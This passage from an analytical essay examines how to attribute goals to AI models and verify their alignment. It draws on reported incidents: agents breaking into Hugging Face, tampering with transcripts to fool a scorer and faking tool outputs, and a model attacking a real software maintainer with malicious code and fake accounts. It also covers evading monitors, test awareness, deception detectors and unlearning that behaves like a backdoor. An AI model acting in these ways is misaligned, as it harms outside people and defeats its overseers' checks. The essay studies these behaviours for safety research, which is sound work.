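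The intentional stance works well here. Someone who didn't know about the agents' false belief would take the break-in for an ordinary theft. The belief explains why agents that already had the answers kept looking for information, and they had written the belief down before the attack began.

The evidence is less clear about what each agent wanted. It might have been trying to pass its own task, help the others, or do a job another agent had assigned it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues say the agents knew this was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

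Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, which suggests that they weren't acting only for their own scores. But the agents that recruited them often looked for volunteers with little budget left. One recruiter argued that an agent had nothing to lose because it had already spoiled its chances. That argument would have little point if the agent didn't care about its own score.

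Alternatively, the agents may have been following instructions. One researcher noted that their training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as legitimate assignments. Investigators could test this by checking whether agents join just as readily when a project has nothing to do with scores. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. Their agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

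Many agents wanted to tamper with their own transcripts, and in the cases the investigators saw, their stated reason was always to fool the automated scorer. They also showed no interest in altering the written reasoning in which they described their cheating, though we would expect them to if they were hiding from human readers. But at least one agent wondered whether anyone was recording its reasoning, so the agents may have left it alone because they thought nobody would see it.

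The records are also imperfect. Agents had faked some tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. Davidson thought interpreters had to be charitable to understand anyone, but the investigators don't know how charitable the model was.

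### Did Mythos 5 know its target was real?

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". UK AISI's first report, quoted by the software developer Willison, left uncertain how far the model recognised that these people were real.

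If the model sincerely believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise, evidence to the contrary should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the attack. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated responses, so that it couldn't harm anyone, and separately asked it about the target.

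After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. This is strong evidence that the attack wasn't simply due to a mistake about the facts, if the model's answers show what it believed while it was working.

A model's answer to a follow-up question may not reflect its reasoning when it acted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, in discussing tests of evaluation awareness, that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues it hadn't put together earlier. Someone who drives to the office on a public holiday would say, if asked, that the office is closed. The models' written reasoning partly fits this explanation, since only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm. In Chalmers's terms, the models'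 belief that the target was real might have been dispositional but not active.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call "motivated reasoning", in which the model concludes that its plan is acceptable instead of properly weighing the evidence. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. All the invalid reasons also supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would justify carrying on.

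This last point is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model could only argue otherwise with bad reasons, and we would expect bad reasons to favour "simulated" even if the model had no motive to reach that conclusion. A better test would include targets that are simulated, to see whether the model ever argues badly that they are real. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task, although the evidence didn't support this. That fits motivated reasoning better than a constant tendency to make mistakes.

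When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 replays. They still find those three attacks concerning, but the large drop counts against the idea that the model would do whatever it took to complete the task. The model responded much more to being told not to attack than to facts that should have made the instruction unnecessary.

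The researchers also suggest that training to behave well may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This is compatible with motivated reasoning, since the same training might have failed to correct a bias towards finishing the task. They say they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to be confident about either cause.

The mistaken-belief explanation is more plausible in other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had given them access. Models in both sets of incidents attacked real targets, but the models in these four had much better reason to think that nobody could be harmed.

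### Different reasons for not attacking

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was more general. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main kind of reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
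| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same record on delivery, but their reasons suggest they would behave differently if an attack were easier. These reasons are only indicative, because many runs contained a mixture of reasons and some were hard to interpret. They also come from the models themselves, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify them.

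The researchers also had difficulty comparing these models because the models differed in how often they questioned whether the situation was real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have attacked because it thought nobody could be harmed. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Claude models suspected this far more often and attacked much less. They might have better goals or be better at recognising when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which of these explains the improvement.

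### Is it misleading to talk about motives?

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, criticizes how people in the AI industry describe such incidents. For example, a former Anthropic researcher claimed that the agents broke into Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded. Wijk and colleagues concluded something similar. Salvaggio agrees that it can be useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but objects to treating this as the only explanation worth having and ignoring Dennett's design stance, and with it the developers' decisions. Salvaggio argues that this moves responsibility from the company to the machine.

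The Hugging Face case partly supports this criticism. OpenAI gave many agents impossible tasks, launched tens of thousands of them at once, and let some run for days. Wijk and colleagues include these conditions in their explanation. But the conditions don't explain why agents that could already produce the answers would attack a company to learn about a scorer. We would also need to know what the agents believed about the scorer. Salvaggio also rejects a strict design stance on which a model's behaviour is completely predictable.

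Järviniemi and colleagues define "motivated reasoning" by how the model treats evidence, though the term may suggest a human-like inner struggle. Someone who dislikes the term could keep the definition and still test whether the model's errors favour continuing with its task. The two kinds of explanation also suggest different repairs. If the model's reasoning is biased towards finishing its task, its developer can try to change its training. Whatever the model's motives, UK AISI can make its own tests more secure, and has been doing so. Ascribing a motive to a model does not excuse the people who built and ran it.

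## What can be verified about alignment if goals are partly indeterminate?

The researchers who replayed Mythos 5's attack couldn't be sure what the model had believed, but they measured how often it attacked when they changed its record of the task. Others can check those results without a theory of goals. A network's weights and input fix the probability of every possible next token, and therefore of every possible reply. The user gets one reply sampled from those probabilities, which rounding differences between chips can shift slightly. Even if there is no fact about what a model wants, there is still a fact about what it would be likely to do on any given input.

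### Too many inputs to test

A developer could try to verify a model's behavior instead of its goals, but there are too many possible inputs to check them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that a table of everything GPT-3 could output would also take many more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Testing a sample of inputs can show how often a model misbehaves on similar inputs, but it is a poor guide to behavior on rare inputs and in new situations.

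Verifiers still want to know a model's goals because goals help predict what it will do in untested situations. If a coding agent's goal is to produce working code, we can expect it not to alter a correct test, even in a programming language its developer never tested it in. Certifying that the agent has this goal means certifying a very large number of such predictions at once.

This also suggests when it matters that two goals fit a model equally well. A verifier can compare what each goal implies about the model's behaviour on untested inputs, the effects of editing the network, and the effects of further training. If all these predictions match, as they do for "maximises this reward" and "minimises the same reward with its sign reversed", choosing between the goals changes only the description. If any predictions differ, there is a fact about what the model would do in that case, and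 at least one prediction is wrong. A verifier who picks a goal without evidence may then certify the wrong prediction.

One practical case is unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Afterwards the model fails questions on the subject, either because the knowledge is gone or because something stops the model from using it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge, and that some worked much like a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular cue switches on.

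A model should give the same wrong answers on an ordinary exam whether its knowledge is hidden or lost, but further training should distinguish the two cases. Hidden knowledge could come back quickly, while a model that had lost it would have to learn it again. A developer who relied on the exam to certify that a model knew nothing about attacking networks might therefore release a model whose knowledge a user could easily restore.

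### Which examples are deceptive?

Many developers want a detector that flags when a model is deceiving someone. One common proposal is a probe that reads the model's activations. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such examples.

Strategic deception here means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. Researchers who label a model "deceptive" in this sense are already making a claim about what it believes and intends. As with a probe for goals, they need to know beforehand what the detector is supposed to find.

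Misleading behaviour isn't enough to show an intent to deceive. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden, but it may only have learnt that whining opens the door. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. One could test the dog by seeing what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably isn't tracking what the owner believes.

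Smith and colleagues give a similar example, in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learnt to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or acquired a habit of being harsher about some nationalities. The equivalent of the sceptical owner here would be to tell the model that the monitor is off. If it then began to mention nationality openly, the concealment would look more like a plan.

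Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty, the instructions tell the model to play a secret service agent at a facility that has had a security breach. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model was treating the scene as fiction, it may not have been lying, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying to the audience. But it may not have considered whether the scene was fictional until somebody asked.

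Some of a model's false statements may not contradict what it believes at the time. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instructions may have changed its belief about its identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and in the MASK scenarios, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. If the instructions did change Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie, and a detector that didn't flag it would be correct.

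Smith and colleagues also describe a prompt in which the user asks a question about viruses, requests a single-letter answer, and says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which would be strange if it were trying to deceive the user. They suggest that the model was combining its tendency to refuse with the instruction to reply with a letter. They also mention the possibility that it was trying to deceive the user but was bad at hiding it.

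### Five ways around the labelling problem

One workaround is to look for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its reason for making them. Examples of these are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception. But researchers still have to know what the model believes, and it isn't clear whether a false statement made in role-play should count.

Another approach is to label an example as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing down their plans. However, this method would label every case of silent deception as honest, so the test couldn't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of writing about deception. This problem is more pressing with newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability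 team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers can also train a belief into a model, for example with documents from an invented world where the belief is true, but they can't assume that the training worked. Smith and colleagues cite research by Slocum and colleagues in which some implanted beliefs took hold and others, especially implausible ones, did not. If researchers then train the model to conceal the belief, they lose the most obvious way to check that it is there. They could choose beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says, but this limits which beliefs they can study.

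Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents in realistic tasks. In a conversation, a model's words are its only actions, so if it contradicts itself, nothing else shows which statement it believed. An agent's actions can conflict with what it says. But realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations. The investigators of Mythos 5's attack, for example, had to test whether the model had mistaken its target for part of the exercise.

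The remaining option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on serious ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody could currently show that this had worked, though they don't claim that it will fail. A company would want good evidence before it paused a release because of a detector.

Not all of these difficulties show that there is no fact about deception. Further experiments could settle the loan case, and Smith and colleagues believe that strategic deception can in principle be identified in AI systems, as it can in intelligent animals. But they take roughly Dennett's view of belief, and accept that when two attributions make the same predictions, there may be no fact about which is correct. For example, someone who has left a keycard at home may not have a belief about whether it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface.

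On this view, researchers could base labels on how a model would act in related situations, such as whether it would say the same thing if the listener were sceptical, if it knew the fiction was over, or if the truth would serve its purpose better. If the answers all support the same label, the label is safe. If they don't, "deceptive" may be a borderline description, and a detector that disagrees with the label isn't necessarily wrong. Researchers could test detectors only on examples that count as deceptive on every reasonable interpretation. There might be few of these, and a detector that did well on them could still fail on less clear cases.

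### Claims that hold on every decomposition

Philosophers have a similar approach to vague words, called supervaluationism. Suppose any cut-off for "tall" between 1.75 and 1.9 metres is acceptable. A man of two metres is tall on every acceptable cut-off, so it is true that he is tall. A man of 1.6 metres is tall on none, so it is false that he is tall. A man of 1.8 metres is tall on some but not others, so it is indeterminate whether he is tall.

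We can apply the same test to claims about a network, with admissible decompositions in place of acceptable cut-offs. A claim is determinately true if it holds on every admissible decomposition, determinately false if it fails on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise.

The two-neuron chatbot has dictionaries A, B and C, and we count b₁ as the approval feature in B. The table shows how the chatbot's score for making a statement would change if we deleted the approval feature.

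| Claim | A | B | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without approval, it would be less ready to tell a welcome falsehood | 2 falls to 0 | 2 falls to 0 | 2 falls to 0 | Determinately true |
| Without approval, it would be less ready to tell a welcome truth | 4 falls to 2 | 4 falls to 0 | 4 stays at 4 | Indeterminate |

The claim about falsehoods also holds in all of the infinitely many dictionaries made by shifting part of one feature into the other. On a welcome falsehood, the accuracy feature is inactive, so the whole activation counts as approval in every such dictionary. A developer can accept the claim without choosing a dictionary, even though it concerns the chatbot's internal workings and nobody could infer it from the scores alone.

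An either-or claim can be true when neither of its parts is. "Approval either contributes to the chatbot's truthful statements or doesn't" is true under each of the three dictionaries, but neither half is true under all three. Similarly, an auditor might establish that an agent wants either to pass tests or to get the user's approval, and prepare for both, even if there is no fact about which it wants.

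The test requires more evidence to declare a model safe than to raise a concern. To certify that approval plays no part when the chatbot tells the truth, a developer would need that claim to hold on every admissible dictionary, and it fails on A and B. But if a dangerous goal appears on just one admissible decomposition, the developer has reason to look for inputs on which a system with that goal would behave differently.

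### Who decides what is admissible?

These verdicts depend on which decompositions we admit. If we admit only the sparsest dictionary, only C remains, and the claim about welcome truths is determinately false. Cammarata regards a network's own mechanisms as its legible building blocks. If we admit only the neurons on that basis, only A remains, and the same claim is determinately true. Either rule removes the indeterminacy, but they give opposite answers, so a definite verdict is only as well justified as the choice of rule.

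A technical detail, such as whether coefficients can be negative, can matter just as much. The claim that deleting approval would make the chatbot *more* ready to tell a welcome truth is false on A, B and C, and throughout A's family if no coefficient is negative. But some newer autoencoders allow negative coefficients. One member of the family then describes the activation (2, 2) as an approval contribution of (−2, 0) plus an accuracy contribution of (4, 2). Deleting approval leaves (4, 2), which raises the score from 4 to 6. The claim is true on this decomposition and false on others, so it is now indeterminate.

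A rule that admits too many decompositions makes almost every claim about a network's internals indeterminate. Autoencoders with partly random features can score nearly as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests, and an unrestricted mapping can match a network to any algorithm that solves its task. If all of these are admissible, the only claims likely to hold under all of them are claims about the network's outputs, which a developer could have made without looking inside.

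Joshi and colleagues suggest a more principled approach, in which researchers state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they can perform, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that those interventions can't tell apart. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same for every explanation in a class and differs between classes. In their example, a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts can't recover sentiment or topic separately if the two always change together. A claim about the two combined might be justified, but not one about sentiment alone. The chatbot's data have the same problem, because no statement in them is both accurate and unwelcome.

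An equivalence class can shrink when researchers find new interventions, so a claim that is open now may become determinate later. But a claim that already holds for every candidate in the class will still hold as candidates are ruled out. This stability is useful in a safety claim, although it depends on the class having included all the candidates from the start.

In practice, nobody can list every admissible decomposition of a language model. Researchers could take a sample, such as several autoencoders with different seeds and sizes plus the model's own neurons, and check a claim about goals on each. Disagreement would show that the claim depends on the method, but agreement would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the methods may share a bias. It would also help to set the rule for judging the model beforehand, and preferably to have someone other than the developer choose it,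 because a developer who picks the rule after seeing the results may well be able to find one that the model passes.

### The case for full understanding

Researchers could also try to reduce the number of rival accounts by working out everything a network does. According to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, this might make it possible to predict how a model will act in new situations, change its goals safely and audit its alignment with high confidence.

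*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares full understanding of a model to using a debugger on a faulty program. Without a debugger, a programmer prints a few values at a time and may be misled. The essay argues that an alignment method is more likely to keep working on future models if we know why it works on present ones.

Interpretability research has made progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens and have 64 channels each. The essay's author and colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models they trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. The essay acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero under the strictest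 measures anyone has devised.

One commenter doubted that the goal was attainable because models contain too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Even a single question can require all of that detail, since a perfect answer has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it. The commenter saw little difference between aiming for a fairly robust answer and less ambitious approaches.

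Fully reverse-engineering a model could establish things that testing can't, such as that no input of a certain kind would lead it to disable its monitoring. But it wouldn't necessarily make the model's goals determinate. We already understand the chatbot's layer completely, because it only adds two numbers, yet the claim about welcome truths is still indeterminate. Full understanding would make this indeterminacy less important, because a developer who could work out the model's behavior from its mechanism would no longer need to attribute a goal to it to predict what it would do in new situations.

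### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete understanding still seems far out of reach, though they don't rule it out. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measure progress with proxy tasks, tests that give clear feedback now and seem related to the eventual goal.

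Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains how researchers countered this. They compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%.

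This showed, without a complete decomposition, that the original 0% was not good evidence of alignment. The 8% came from a network with altered activations, so it doesn't estimate how often the released model misbehaves. The subtraction might also have changed more than the model's suspicion of being tested.

The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced its decision. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and Nanda says it learned little about whether they were useful from improving their reconstruction scores. On practical tasks, autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. But when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations) did better.

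Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift in December 2026. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved from trying to understand networks fully to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Recent incidents increased the demand for such investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

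A pragmatic programme can verify fairly limited claims, such as how often a monitor catches known kinds of misconduct, or whether a particular edit would have prevented an incident. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code, which may have been sabotage or confusion. Investigators would have to build a rigorous case about that one action, but they could do so without showing that the model is free of deception everywhere else. Whether it was sabotage still depends on the model's intention, so investigators will sometimes find two descriptions that fit the incident equally well. They can then report which changes would have prevented the incident, even if they can't say which description is right.

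One commenter on the DeepMind announcement objected to the approach, arguing that much of the field no longer even aspires to solve misalignment and that great discoveries seldom come from planning for impact. Others replied that most progress is incremental. More important for verification, a commenter on the OpenAI essay pointed out that using a detector's output to shape training rewards models for hiding whatever the detector picks up. A detector that passed its tests last year might then miss the same conduct in a newer model. Full understanding might be harder to evade, but a developer deciding whether to release a model now can't use it.

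### Does indeterminacy excuse developers from looking?

Even if goals can be indeterminate, nobody can know that a model's goals were indeterminate in a particular incident without examining the relevant facts. Until someone does, the answer is unknown, and a company can't use indeterminacy to argue that investigators have nothing to find. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in never mentions activations or interpretability.

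Even when an agent's motive is indeterminate, developers can test whether it would have joined an attack if it had known that no scorer would read its transcript, whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it, and whether the behaviour returns after more training. These questions have answers on any theory of goals, but investigators can find them only if the developer has kept the model and lets them run it.

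A developer who says that there is no fact about a model's goals can't also assure the public that it has the right ones. The developer would have to justify releasing the model by its behavior in tests and by safeguards that work whatever its goals are, such as limits on what it can access and the ability to shut it down.
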